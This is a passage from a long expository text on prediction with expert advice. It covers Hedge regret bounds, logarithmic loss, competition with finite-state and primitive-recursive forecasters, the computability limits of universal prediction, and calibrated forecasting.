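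The notation is easier with β = e^(−η), where η is the learning rate. An expert with m mistakes then has weight e^(−ηm). If a share F of the weight is on the wrong bit, the logarithm of W changes by

ln(1 − F + F e^(−η)) ≤ −ηF + η²/8.

As functions of η, both sides of this inequality are zero with slope −F at η = 0. The second derivative of the left side is the variance of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1, so it never exceeds 1/4. The second derivative of the right side is exactly 1/4, so the left side never exceeds the right.

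Let E be the forecaster's expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of the F's over all T rounds. Since ln W starts at ln N and ends no lower than −ηm,

−ηm ≤ ln N − ηE + η²T/8,

and therefore

E − m ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The two terms pull in opposite directions. With a small η the forecaster takes a long time to abandon poor experts, which makes the first term large. With a large η it reacts to leads that arose by luck, and this makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at

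η = √(8 ln N / T), where regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2) expected mistakes.

The bound doubles to √(2T ln N) when regret is measured in payoff instead of mistakes. Freund and Schapire's bound was looser, at √(2T ln N) + ln N mistakes, because they used a cruder inequality for the change in W. The tuned learning rate is still in use. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts with Hedge, gives the same formula for the rate when losses range from 0 to 1.

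### Why many experts cost at least this much

Coin tosses again show that little improvement is possible. If the adversary tosses a fair coin for each bit, any forecaster makes T/2 mistakes on average. If each of the N experts also tosses their own coin for each prediction, each expert averages T/2 mistakes too, with a standard deviation of √T/2, but the forecaster is compared with the luckiest of them.

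For large T, the counts roughly follow a normal distribution. The chance that one expert finishes z standard deviations below the average is of the order e^(−z²/2), which equals 1/N when z = √(2 ln N). So the luckiest of N experts typically finishes about that far below the average, with

T/2 − √(2 ln N) × √T/2 = T/2 − √((T ln N)/2)

mistakes. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes the benchmark as having K tries, one for each expert, while the algorithm gets just one. On some sequence of bits and predictions the forecaster's regret must be at least as large as this average gap.

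Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues made the argument rigorous in *How to Use Expert Advice* by proving that the minimax regret divided by √((T ln N)/2) tends to 1 as T and then N go to infinity. So no method can improve on the constant in Hedge's bound for long games with many experts.

The limit is less informative when there are few experts. For the two constant experts and 100 rounds, Hedge's formula bounds the regret at √(50 ln 2), or 5.9 mistakes, while Cover's optimal forecaster has a regret of 4.0. A forecaster who relies on the Hedge bound can be sure of matching a coin tosser only if at least 56 of the 100 bits are the same, compared with 54 for Cover's forecaster.

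Most of this gap comes from the algorithm rather than from a loose proof. On a sequence that alternates 1, 0 for 84 rounds and ends with sixteen 1s, the better constant expert makes 42 mistakes, while Hedge with η = 0.235 makes more than 47.5 in expectation. Unlike Cover's forecaster, Hedge with a fixed η does not use the number of rounds left. When 1s lead 0s by 6, it bets about 0.61 on another 1 whether 50 or 94 rounds have passed, although Cover's forecaster bets everything after 94. Exact solutions for three or more experts came only in 2016 and later.

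In return, Hedge needs no simulation and scales to long lists. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, its bound is

√(10,000 × 6.91 / 2) ≈ 186 mistakes,

or less than two per hundred rounds. The learning rate is 0.074, so each mistake costs an expert about 7 per cent of their weight. If the best expert is right 60 per cent of the time, the forecaster is right at least 58.1 per cent of the time in expectation. A million experts would raise the bound only to 263, since squaring the number of experts doubles ln N.

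With the same figures, the bound beats coin tossing only if the best expert makes fewer than 4,814 mistakes, an error rate of 48.1 per cent. If all 1,000 experts guessed at random, the luckiest would make about 4,838 mistakes on average, so the best expert has to do only slightly better than that for the guarantee to be useful.

### When the best expert is nearly perfect

A forecaster who follows a nearly perfect expert shouldn't have to pay for 10,000 rounds of noise. In the bound for randomised Weighted Majority, T does not appear at all, only m. Suppose the forecaster knows a number K that the best expert's mistakes will not exceed. Choosing β to suit K, Freund and Schapire obtain a regret of at most √(2K ln N) + ln N, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improve this to

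√(K ln N) + (log2 N)/2 expected mistakes.

When K = 0, the regret is half of log2 N, the halving algorithm's mistake bound. If K stays fixed as the number of rounds T grows, the regret per round falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T.

To get a bound in terms of T, the forecaster adds an expert who always predicts the opposite of the first. One of these two errs in at most half the rounds, so K can be set to T/2, and the leading term becomes √((T ln(N + 1))/2).

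The improvement over Freund and Schapire depends on a guessing rule from a 1990 paper by Vladimir Vovk, or a simpler one with the same guarantee. Randomised Weighted Majority guesses 1 with probability r when the experts predicting 1 hold a share r of the weight. The improved rules move that probability closer to 0 or 1. In the extreme case β = 0, one of them never guesses 1 if r is below 0.15, always guesses 1 if r is above about 0.85, and increases the probability linearly in between.

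These rules are also where the method departs from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that one expert, drawn at random, produced the bits, and that noise then flipped each bit with probability β/(1 + β). For experts who predict only 0 or 1, the normalised weights β^m are the posterior probabilities that each expert was the one drawn. A Bayesian who accepted this model would always guess the likelier bit, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that such a deterministic vote performs badly in the worst case. The forecaster can use the Bayesian weights without assuming the model, but it has to give a probability instead of always choosing the likelier bit.

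The table compares the bounds for 1,000 experts when the best one makes 20 mistakes. None of them depends on the number of rounds.

| Rule | Upper bound on mistakes |
|---|---|
| Weighted Majority, β = 1/2 | 72 |
| Weighted Majority, best β | 70 |
| Binomial weights | 65 |
| Randomised Weighted Majority, β = 1/2 | 41.5 (expected) |
| Vovk's guessing rule, tuned to K = 20 | 36.7 (expected) |

The binomial weights, the best β and the tuned version of Vovk's rule all require the forecaster to know the limit of 20 in advance.

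### An unknown number of rounds

Tuning β requires T or K, which the forecaster often doesn't know. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues start with a low guess for the best expert's mistakes and tune β to it. When the guess proves too low, the algorithm multiplies it by a fixed factor and resets every weight to 1. The regret is then about 3.3√(m ln N) for large m, where m is the best expert's actual number of mistakes. If m were known in advance, the constant would be 1 instead of 3.3.

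Resetting the weights discards everything learned about the experts. Yaroshinsky, El-Yaniv and Seiden (2004), in *How to Better Use Expert Advice*, report that an algorithm published in 2002, which adjusts the learning rate as it runs, had reduced the factor to 2.83. Their algorithm still works in phases, but it corrects the weights at the start of each phase instead of erasing them. Its factor approaches √2, or about 1.41.

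If only T is unknown, a learning rate that decreases over time is enough. *From Many Models, One* gives the rate in round t as 2√(ln N / t), which keeps the regret of order √(T ln N) at every stopping time. Putting this rate into the proof for Hedge gives a bound of √(T ln N), which is √2 times the bound for a known T. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 186 to 263.

### Expected and realised mistakes

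The bounds for randomised forecasters limit an average over the forecaster's own coin tosses, and a single game may turn out worse. The difference between realised and expected mistakes is a running total to which each round adds an amount that averages zero, given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to such totals. In the form that *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) states, with steps no larger than 1, it gives

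probability of a gap of c or more ≤ 2e^(−c²/(2T)).

Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 272 mistakes or more thus has a probability of at most 5 per cent. A sharper bound, which uses the fact that each step lies in an interval of length 1, halves that gap to 136. Luck with the coins can therefore matter almost as much as the regret bound of 186. Both quantities grow like √T, so neither affects the long-run rate of mistakes.

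In games with few mistakes, the gap is smaller. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if the expected number of mistakes is at most b, the chance of making more than (1 + a)b is at most e^(−a²b/3), for any a between 0 and 1. For the randomised forecaster in the table, with b = 41.5, the chance of more than 61 mistakes is below 5 per cent, whatever the length of the game.

These results require fresh randomness in each round. Against an oblivious adversary, the forecaster could instead draw one random number at the start and compare it with the weight on 1 in every round. Its expected number of mistakes would stay the same, but an unlucky draw could cause mistakes in many rounds. An adaptive adversary could also work out the number from the guesses.

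### Why logarithmic loss costs only ln N

The √T term disappears under some other loss functions, such as logarithmic loss. Under this loss, a forecaster states a probability for each bit and loses −ln p, where p is the probability given to the bit that occurred. A forecast of 80 per cent for a 1 loses 0.22 if the bit is 1 and 1.61 if it is 0.

Because logarithms turn products into sums, an expert's total loss is −ln of the product of these probabilities, which is the probability the expert gave to the whole sequence. Let the forecaster give each sequence the average of the N experts' probabilities. This average is at least 1/N times the highest of them. Hence

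forecaster's loss ≤ best expert's loss + ln N

on every sequence of any length. With 1,000 experts the regret is at most 6.9.

For example, suppose expert A always assigns probability 0.8 to a 1 and expert B always assigns it 0.2. They assign the sequence 1, 1, 0 probabilities of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, which average 0.08. The forecaster reaches this number round by round, weighting each expert by the probability it assigned to the bits so far. Its forecasts for a 1 are 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765, so it assigns the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.235 = 0.08. The regret is ln(0.128/0.08) = 0.47, which is below ln 2 = 0.69.

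Vovk's aggregating algorithm, from the same 1990 paper as his guessing rule, explains why this works for some losses and fails for others. It reduces weights in the same way as Hedge. Let v be an expert's share of the total weight. For each possible bit y, the algorithm computes

g(y) = −(1/η) × ln(sum over experts of v × e^(−η × the expert's loss if y comes)).

On outcome y, the total weight is multiplied by exactly e^(−η g(y)). If the forecaster can always find a forecast that loses at most g(0) on a 0 and at most g(1) on a 1, the proof by total weight gives a regret of at most (ln N)/η. Losses that always permit such a forecast are called η-mixable. *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) stresses that the bound holds for all T and for every sequence. For logarithmic loss, η can be 1, and g(y) is −ln of the weighted average probability assigned to y. *Generalised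 Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) credits Vovk with observing that the algorithm then becomes a Bayesian mixture.

Under absolute loss, which equals the chance of a wrong guess, the required forecast may not exist. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one is certain the next bit is 0 while the other is certain it is 1. Then g(0) and g(1) are both about 1/2 − η/8 for small η, but any forecast loses at least 1/2 on one of the two bits. The forecaster's loss can therefore exceed g by about η/8 in every round, or about ηT/8 over T rounds. The same term appears in Hedge's bound, where balancing it in the choice of η produced the square root.

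The achievable regret depends on how the loss treats a compromise between experts. If one expert forecasts 0.8 and another 0.2, a forecast of 0.5 has a logarithmic loss of 0.69 whichever bit comes, while the experts lose 0.92 on average. This saving offsets the loss incurred in finding the better expert. Under absolute loss, the compromise loses 0.5, the same as the experts' average, so there is no saving. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) prove in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions* that the usual losses fall into these two classes. As the number of experts N and the number of rounds T grow, the minimax regret approaches ln N for logarithmic loss and (1/2) ln N for squared loss. For absolute loss and similar losses, any general bound must be at least of order √(T ln N).

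If the forecaster knows T and can simulate the experts, it can sometimes do better than ln N. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues restate a theorem by Yuri Shtarkov about a forecaster that gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability any expert gives it. This forecaster has the same regret on all 2^T sequences, and no forecaster can guarantee a smaller regret. Both properties also hold for Cover's forecaster for the two constant experts.

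A small regret in logarithmic loss does not imply a small regret in mistakes. When the bits and the experts' predictions are all coin tosses, the luckiest of 1,000 experts makes on average about 162 fewer mistakes over 10,000 rounds than any forecaster, whatever loss the forecaster tries to minimise. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues suggest using logarithmic loss where there is a choice, because the algorithms and proofs are simpler, but they add that the goal is often to make few mistakes.

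## Competing with whole classes of predictors, from finite-state machines in 1992 to computable rules in 2026

The bound for Hedge, √((T ln N)/2) mistakes, grows so slowly with the number of experts that a forecaster might be tempted to add every expert imaginable. Suppose the list contains all 2^T sequences of length T, with one expert predicting each. Then ln N is T ln 2, and the bound becomes

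√(T² ln 2 / 2) ≈ 0.59T mistakes.

Guessing by coin toss never gives a regret above T/2, whoever the experts are, so a bound of 0.59T is useless. The formula stops being useful with far fewer experts, at e^(T/2), or about 5 × 10^21 for 100 rounds, because the bound has already reached T/2.

In *Universal Prediction*, Merhav and Feder (1998) describe the problem as overfitting, because only someone who has already seen the sequence could pick the rule that fits it perfectly. They restrict the comparison to predictors with limited memory or computing power, limits that real forecasters face anyway. The guarantee can still be meaningful when the class is very large, or even infinite.

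### Regret as fit to noise

The number of experts is a crude measure of how demanding a class is. Two experts who disagree only in round 1 are nearly the same expert, and the minimax regret against them is half a mistake however long the game lasts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an exact measure for experts whose predictions ignore the past bits, such as one who follows a calendar. Let f(t) be an expert's bet in round t, and let Z(t) be the result of a fair coin toss, written as +1 or −1. Then

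minimax regret = ½ × average of the largest f(1)Z(1) + f(2)Z(2) + … + f(T)Z(T), in mistakes,

where "largest" refers to the best expert for the given tosses and the average runs over all possible tosses. The sum is an expert's payoff on pure noise. A class is therefore hard to compete with to the extent that some member happens to fit random noise well.

| Experts | Minimax regret in mistakes |
|---|---|
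| A single expert | 0 |
| Two who differ only in round 1 | 1/2 |
| The two constant experts | about 0.40√T |
| All whose stated probability only rises, or only falls, over time | at most of order √(T log T) |
| All 2^T sequences | T/2 |

The fourth class is infinite, but its experts fit noise badly because none of them can change direction. Whatever the sequence of coin tosses, some expert in the last class matches it perfectly.

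If the experts react to past bits, the same average is only a lower bound on the minimax regret. For an upper bound, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi return to counting, with one simplification. A class can include every weighted average of its experts' probabilities, with fixed weights, without increasing the minimax regret, because an expert who states such an average makes at least as many expected mistakes as the best of the experts being averaged.

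They apply this to Markov experts of order k, whose prediction depends only on the last k bits. There are 2^k possible contexts, and a deterministic expert assigns a guess to each, which gives 2^(2^k) experts. Experts who assign probabilities to the contexts are averages of these. Hedge's bound then becomes

0.59 × √(2^k × T) mistakes,

and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that no forecaster can improve on the order √(2^k × T) in long games. With a memory of 10 bits and a million rounds, the bound is about 18,800 mistakes, or just under two per hundred rounds. With a memory of 20 bits there are more contexts than rounds, and the bound again exceeds T/2.

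### Finite-state machines and Lempel–Ziv parsing

A finite-state machine can keep track of facts that a fixed number of recent bits can't reveal, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Feder and colleagues define finite-state predictability as the lowest long-run error rate of such machines, letting the number of rounds grow first and then the number of states S. The best machine may differ from sequence to sequence, but they look for a single forecaster that matches the best machine on every sequence.

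Their first solution tracks every S-state machine at once, which they call prohibitively complex. It is also unnecessary, because a Markov expert with a long enough memory does almost as well as any finite-state machine. On any sequence, the best Markov expert of order k has an error rate at most

√(ln S / (2(k + 1)))

above that of the best S-state machine. The proof rests on how little a machine can store. Its state holds at most log2 S bits of information about the past. Knowing the state at the start of a window of k + 1 rounds therefore adds at most log2 S bits to what the window itself reveals, and this small amount is spread over k + 1 predictions. The result matters mainly in the limit. To guarantee a gap of at most five percentage points against 16 states, the formula requires a memory of 554 bits.

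A practical forecaster's memory has to grow with the sequence, but slowly enough that each context occurs often. Feder and colleagues get this growth from Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's data compression algorithm, which cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that has not yet been a phrase. For example, 00101010100 becomes 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100.

The forecaster puts each bit into a bin labelled with the bits that precede it in the current phrase. It estimates the probability of a 1 in each bin as (number of 1s + 1) / (number of bits + 2).

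| Bin | Bits so far | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2/7 |
| After 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4/5 |
| After 01 | 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| After 010 | 0 | 1/3 |

The forecaster guesses the likelier bit when the estimate is clearly above or below one half. When the estimate is close to one half, the forecaster randomises, with probabilities that change smoothly with the estimate. A forecaster who instead followed the majority and tossed a coin only for exact ties would be wrong 75 per cent of the time on 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

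Phrases get longer as the sequence continues, because a short string can be a new phrase only once. In each phrase, only the first k bits have fewer than k bits of context, and their share of the sequence shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the forecaster does as well as the best Markov expert of every order, and so as well as the best finite-state machine of any size. But the regret per round shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million reduces that expression by a factor of 1.4. Another group independently proposed the same method for loading pages of computer memory before a program requests them.

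### Every program with bounded loops

A machine with a fixed number of states cannot count without limit, so it can fail to predict a sequence that depends on counting. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) competes with a far larger class, the primitive-recursive forecasters. A primitive-recursive program must fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts, so it cannot search indefinitely and always halts. It can still read the entire past, do arithmetic and use more and more memory. The class contains all finite-state machines and Markov experts with rational probabilities. Leshem notes that it also contains trained language models with fixed weights and finite precision, if their computations stay within a primitive-recursive limit.

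These programs can be recognised from their text alone, so another program can list them all as expert 0, expert 1, expert 2 and so on. The list is infinite, and nobody can evaluate infinitely many experts in one round, so Leshem adds them gradually. With rounds counted from 0, expert e enters in round e(e + 1)/2, so the first five enter in rounds 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. By round 10,000, 141 experts are active.

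Expert e also gets an initial weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)), which is Littlestone and Warmuth's scheme for infinite lists with the numbering started at 0. The rest is exponential weighting, as in Hedge. The learning rate starts at 1 and falls by a factor of √2 after 1 round, then after 2 more, then after 4 more, and so on, with the periods doubling. When the rate changes, the algorithm recalculates the weights from each expert's record over all rounds so far.

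An expert who enters late needs a record for the earlier rounds. Leshem treats an inactive expert as having agreed with the aggregate forecast, and charges it the aggregate's own expected mistakes. Adding someone who agrees with an average leaves the average unchanged. The proof can therefore include the whole infinite list, although the algorithm runs only the active experts. After T rounds, the aggregate's regret relative to expert e is at most

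e(e + 1)/2 + √T × [ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43] expected mistakes.

The first term covers the rounds before the expert enters, when the aggregate might be wrong every time and the expert right every time. The logarithm appears because the expert starts with a small weight, and it replaces the ln N in Hedge's bound. The 0.43 arises in the same way as the term ηT/8 in that bound. For any fixed expert, the whole bound grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round has a limit of at most zero on every sequence. The order √T is the best possible because the class contains the two constant experts.

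For expert 100 and a million rounds, the bound is about 14,700 mistakes, or 1.5 per hundred rounds. For expert 1,000 it is about 515,000, which is worse than tossing a coin, though after a billion rounds it falls to less than one mistake per thousand rounds. The bound therefore depends heavily on an expert's place on the list. If the list orders programs by length, a useful program of 100 bits could have a number near 2^100 and would enter after about 2^199 rounds. Leshem does not claim that the method is efficient, and points out that even the active programs may take extremely long to run.

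The guarantee still gives the best achievable error rate for many kinds of random data. If the bits follow a primitive-recursive pattern but noise flips each one independently with probability 0.1, the aggregate's error rate tends to 10 per cent with probability 1, and no computable forecaster can do better in the long run. Leshem proves a similar result for any computable source whose statistics stay the same over time and whose long-run averages converge. The proof shows that prediction by partial matching, an established compression method, is primitive-recursive and therefore on the list.

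The method requires a class that can be listed. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) shows that weighting can fail for classes too large to list. Under logarithmic loss, some of these classes have a forecaster whose regret per round tends to zero, while every weighted mixture of the class's own members has regret proportional to the number of rounds T.

### Why no program can compete with all programs

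The next step would be to compete with every computable forecaster, meaning every forecaster that some program can carry out, including programs with open-ended loops. Such a program may run forever on some inputs, and no general test can identify the programs that will. So no program can list all the computable forecasters and nothing else. A computable method that needs no list would also fail, by an argument that applies to any computable forecaster, however it works.

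Let Q be a computable forecaster. The inverting adversary always picks the bit that Q is less likely to guess, which forces at least T/2 expected mistakes over T rounds. Because Q is computable, this adversary can also be a program that runs Q on the bits so far. If the program can only approximate Q's probabilities, it may pick the wrong bit when they are nearly equal, but Leshem shows that it can still force at least T/3 expected mistakes.

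Because the adversary is a program, its sequence is computable, and some computable forecaster predicts every bit correctly. Q's regret relative to that forecaster is at least T/3, so no computable forecaster can compete with all computable forecasters.

The same argument applies inside smaller classes. If Q were primitive-recursive, the sequence that defeats it would be too, and so would the forecaster that predicts this sequence perfectly. Leshem's aggregate must therefore lie outside the class it competes with. It does, because no primitive-recursive program can run the e-th primitive-recursive program for every e.

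Fortnow and Lutz (2003), in *Prediction and Dimension*, find the same pattern for running times. For each fixed number c, there is a polynomial-time forecaster that makes only finitely many mistakes on every sequence whose t-th bit takes at most about t^c steps to compute. It goes through a list of programs for these sequences and follows the first that agrees with all the bits so far. But if c may be any number, no polynomial-time forecaster can guarantee to be right more than half the time on every such sequence. An adversary that runs the forecaster needs only a little more time than the forecaster, so its sequence can also be computed in polynomial time.

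The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) restates it as a conflict between two conditions on a universal prediction method. The method should eventually pick up every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method can satisfy both conditions.

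Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal satisfies only the first. One version is a weighted mixture of all computable probability distributions over sequences. Its regret in logarithmic loss relative to a computable forecaster with initial weight w is at most ln(1/w), on every sequence and for any number of rounds. This extends the ln N bound from the previous section to unequal weights and an infinite list of forecasters. But no program can compute the mixture. In a later version, which Leonid Levin made rigorous, a program can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below but can't determine how close it has come. Sterkenburg observes that anyone who accepts only computable predictors has to exclude the mixture too.

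Putnam also wanted an inductive logic to use a language rich enough for science. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this makes the conflict worse. They examine Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework, which assigns probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula exists, so the probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. Mercier and colleagues then try a weaker framework based on what is provable. It allows probabilities that are definable in arithmetic, but none that are computable.

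Leshem gets around this by excluding some of the competitors. The same method works for any class that a program can list and run, such as all forecasters that can be proved to always halt in a fixed theory like Peano arithmetic. This class is larger than the primitive-recursive one but still leaves out some computable forecasters.

### Fifty per cent errors for every expert, almost none for the aggregate

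An aggregate can also do far better than every expert on its list. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run, while the error rate of a version of the aggregate tends to zero.

The sequence consists of blocks, and block k has k³ bits. A program chooses each block by trying the possible strings in order and taking the first one on which each of the first k deterministic forecasters makes between k³/2 − k² and k³/2 + k² mistakes. For k = 10, each of the ten forecasters makes between 400 and 600 mistakes in 1,000 bits.

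Such a string always exists. As in the three-round example, each list of a forecaster's hits and misses comes from exactly one string, so the forecaster's mistakes on a randomly chosen block are distributed like heads in k³ fair coin tosses. The share of strings that fail the test for at least one of the k forecasters is at most 2k × e^(−2k), which is about 4 in 100 million for k = 10. The search therefore always succeeds, which makes the whole sequence computable.

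The test eventually applies to every deterministic forecaster on the list, and it continues to apply from then on. The permitted deviation, k² out of k³ bits, shrinks as a fraction of the block, so the forecaster's error rate tends to one half. The same holds for forecasters who state probabilities, because Leshem can approximate each of them by an average of deterministic ones.

For the aggregate, Leshem adds a series of lookup tables to the list of experts. Table k contains the bits of the first k blocks and predicts 0 after that. Because it is finite, it is primitive-recursive. It makes no mistakes in the first k blocks, but in the long run it is wrong half the time, like every other forecaster in the class. When table k runs out, table k + 1 is already active and is correct for another block. The aggregate moves its weight from one table to the next, so it always has a good expert.

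The blocks grow quickly enough that each table enters before it is needed. Table 10, for example, enters in round 190, and the bits that only it and later tables contain start after round 2,025. The aggregate's expected mistakes grow like √T × log T. By Leshem's bound, it makes at most 546 expected mistakes by the end of block 10, which is 18 per cent of the 3,025 rounds played. By the end of block 100, after about 25.5 million rounds, the bound falls to 0.3 per cent of rounds.

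The two results are consistent because the 50 per cent figure applies to each forecaster over the whole infinite sequence, while the aggregate keeps changing the expert it relies on. No primitive-recursive program can make all these changes, since it would have to generate the tables, and with them the sequence. The regret bound also allows this outcome, because it limits how much worse than an expert the aggregate can be, but not how much better.

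The result depends on the order of the experts, because the proof fails if the tables enter the list too late. To place them early enough, the designer needs the program that generates the sequence, and anyone with that program could predict every bit directly. So the theorem shows how far an aggregate can surpass its members, but gives no method for predicting an unknown sequence.

Another of Leshem's results holds for any order. Logicians divide the primitive-recursive functions into levels, with faster-growing functions at higher levels. For every level from the third up, there is a sequence on which every forecaster at that level is wrong half the time, although a program one level higher generates it. That program is on Leshem's list, so the aggregate's mistakes on the sequence grow only like √T.

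### Errors and information

A sequence that a forecaster predicts well has a short description. Anyone who has the forecaster's program and a list of the rounds in which it was wrong can reconstruct every bit, by running the program and reversing those guesses. If the error rate is γ, and γ is at most one half, the number of possible lists is about 2^(T × H(γ)), where

H(γ) = −γ log2 γ − (1 − γ) log2(1 − γ)

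is the binary entropy function. Specifying one list therefore takes about T × H(γ) bits. For example, 110 errors in 1,000 rounds take at most 500 bits to specify, because H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5.

The information per bit of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints its first T bits, divided by T. Leshem proves that if a computable deterministic forecaster has a long-run error rate of γ, the long-run information per bit is at most the binary entropy H(γ). Every such forecaster must therefore be wrong at least 11 per cent of the time on a sequence with half a bit of information per symbol. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost surely has one bit of information per toss, so the minimum error rate is 50 per cent.

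A given class of forecasters may be unable to predict a sequence with low information content. Leshem's sequence of blocks is computable, so its information per bit tends to zero, but the primitive-recursive forecasters are still wrong half the time. Information content limits the errors only if it is measured under the same restriction that applies to the forecaster.

Feder and colleagues derive such a ceiling for finite-state machines. Let ρ be the number of bits per symbol that the best finite-state compressor needs for a sequence. The finite-state error rate lies between γ, where H(γ) = ρ, and ρ/2. At ρ = 0.5, it is between 11 and 25 per cent.

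When a sequence contains half a bit of information per symbol, the best forecaster's error rate can be as low as 11 per cent or as high as 25 per cent. If noise flips each bit of an alternating sequence with probability 0.11, the errors are spread evenly and the best forecaster is wrong 11 per cent of the time. If instead every odd-numbered bit is a fair coin toss and every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, the forecaster is wrong in half of the odd rounds and none of the even ones, or 25 per cent overall. Compressibility therefore doesn't determine predictability, except at the extremes. If finite-state machines cannot compress a sequence at all, they cannot predict it better than a coin toss, and the reverse is also true.

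Fortnow and Lutz extend this relation to sets of sequences and forecasters that run in polynomial time, using gambling in place of compression. In each round, a gambler divides her capital between 0 and 1 at even odds, and a tax then multiplies her capital by 2^(s − 1). The dimension of a set is the lowest s above which some polynomial-time strategy makes her capital grow without limit on every sequence in the set. On a perfectly predictable sequence, her capital doubles each round before tax, so it still grows after tax for any s above 0. If γ is the lowest error rate that polynomial-time forecasters can guarantee on the set, its dimension lies between 2γ and H(γ). For finite-state machines, the same inequalities give the range that Feder and colleagues found.

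How predictable a sequence is depends on the class of predictors, and the counting sequence is an extreme example. It consists of all binary words in order, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, written one after another. Finite-state machines cannot compress it, so each of them is wrong about half the time in the long run, as it would be on coin flips. But a few lines of code generate the sequence, so its information per bit tends to zero. Counting needs only bounded loops, so a primitive-recursive forecaster predicts every bit correctly, and the error rate of Leshem's aggregate tends to zero.

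## Calibrated probabilities for arbitrary sequences, from 1998 to 2026

Calibration tests a forecaster's probabilities by comparing them with what happened, without using rival predictors. It rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 30 per cent chance of rain.

Let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster states probability p, and m(p) the number of those rounds in which the bit is 1. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, use the standard measure:

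calibration error = sum of |m(p) − p × n(p)| over all stated p.

Suppose a forecaster says 70 per cent ten times and sees five 1s, then says 20 per cent ten times and sees three 1s. The error is |5 − 7| + |3 − 2| = 3. Dividing by the 20 rounds gives an average gap of 15 percentage points between probability and frequency. If the error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, this gap shrinks towards zero.

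Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the practical appeal of calibration with the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, she can unpack her umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain exceeds 70 per cent, without first studying the forecaster's record.

### An adversary who sees the forecast

Suppose the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the bit. It picks 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least one half. These errors never cancel, because the same forecast always brings the same bit, so the calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2.

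As in the guessing game, the adversary doesn't need to see the forecast if the forecaster is deterministic. Foster and Hart trace this problem to work by the statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes in the 1980s.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a randomised forecaster can bring its probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on every sequence. The adversary may know how likely each forecast is, but not which one the forecaster will draw. The expected calibration error over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). Their technical report dates from 1991, and Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

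### Hart's proof in five steps

The game theorist Sergiu Hart found a short proof at a lecture by Foster in 1995. It starts from an easier game, in which the adversary has to reveal its strategy.

1. Allow only N evenly spaced forecasts. For N = 10 these are 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95.
2. Let the adversary reveal its strategy, which may involve coin tosses and react to past forecasts. The forecaster can now compute the true probability that the next bit is 1, and states the nearest allowed value. Rounding shifts each forecast by at most 1/(2N), which adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error.
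3. Add the effect of chance. Each bit has a variance of at most 1/4, so over n rounds with the same forecast the number of 1s misses its expected value by at most √n/2 on average. Summed over the N forecasts, this is largest when each occurs T/N times, and then comes to √(NT)/2.
4. Choose N. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds per forecast for luck to even out. At N = T^(1/3) both terms equal T^(2/3)/2, for a total of T^(2/3).
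5. Apply the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If the forecaster has a good enough reply to every randomised strategy of the adversary, then one randomised strategy does equally well against all of them.

With ten allowed forecasts and 1,000 rounds, the expected error is at most 100, or an average gap of ten percentage points. Lowering that limit to one percentage point takes a million rounds.

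Step 5 is the surprising one. In matching pennies, a player who knows the other's pick can always win, but no single pick wins against both heads and tails. The minimax theorem applies to finite games in which players may randomise, and the calibration game is one of these. But the theorem only shows that a calibrated forecaster exists, not how to construct one.

### Picking each probability to cancel past errors

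Explicit methods record past errors and choose forecasts that tend to offset them. Suppose there have been too few 1s after forecasts of 40 per cent and too many after forecasts of 60 per cent, each by at least one. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, show that the forecaster should choose between these two forecasts by tossing a coin. If the next bit is 0, either the error at 40 per cent grows by 0.4 or the error at 60 per cent shrinks by 0.6. If it is 1, either the error at 40 per cent shrinks by 0.6 or the error at 60 per cent grows by 0.4. The total error falls by 0.1 on average in both cases, so the forecaster doesn't need to judge which bit is more likely. Foster and Hart call the technique forecast-hedging and suggest that "backcasting" would be a better word for it than "forecasting".

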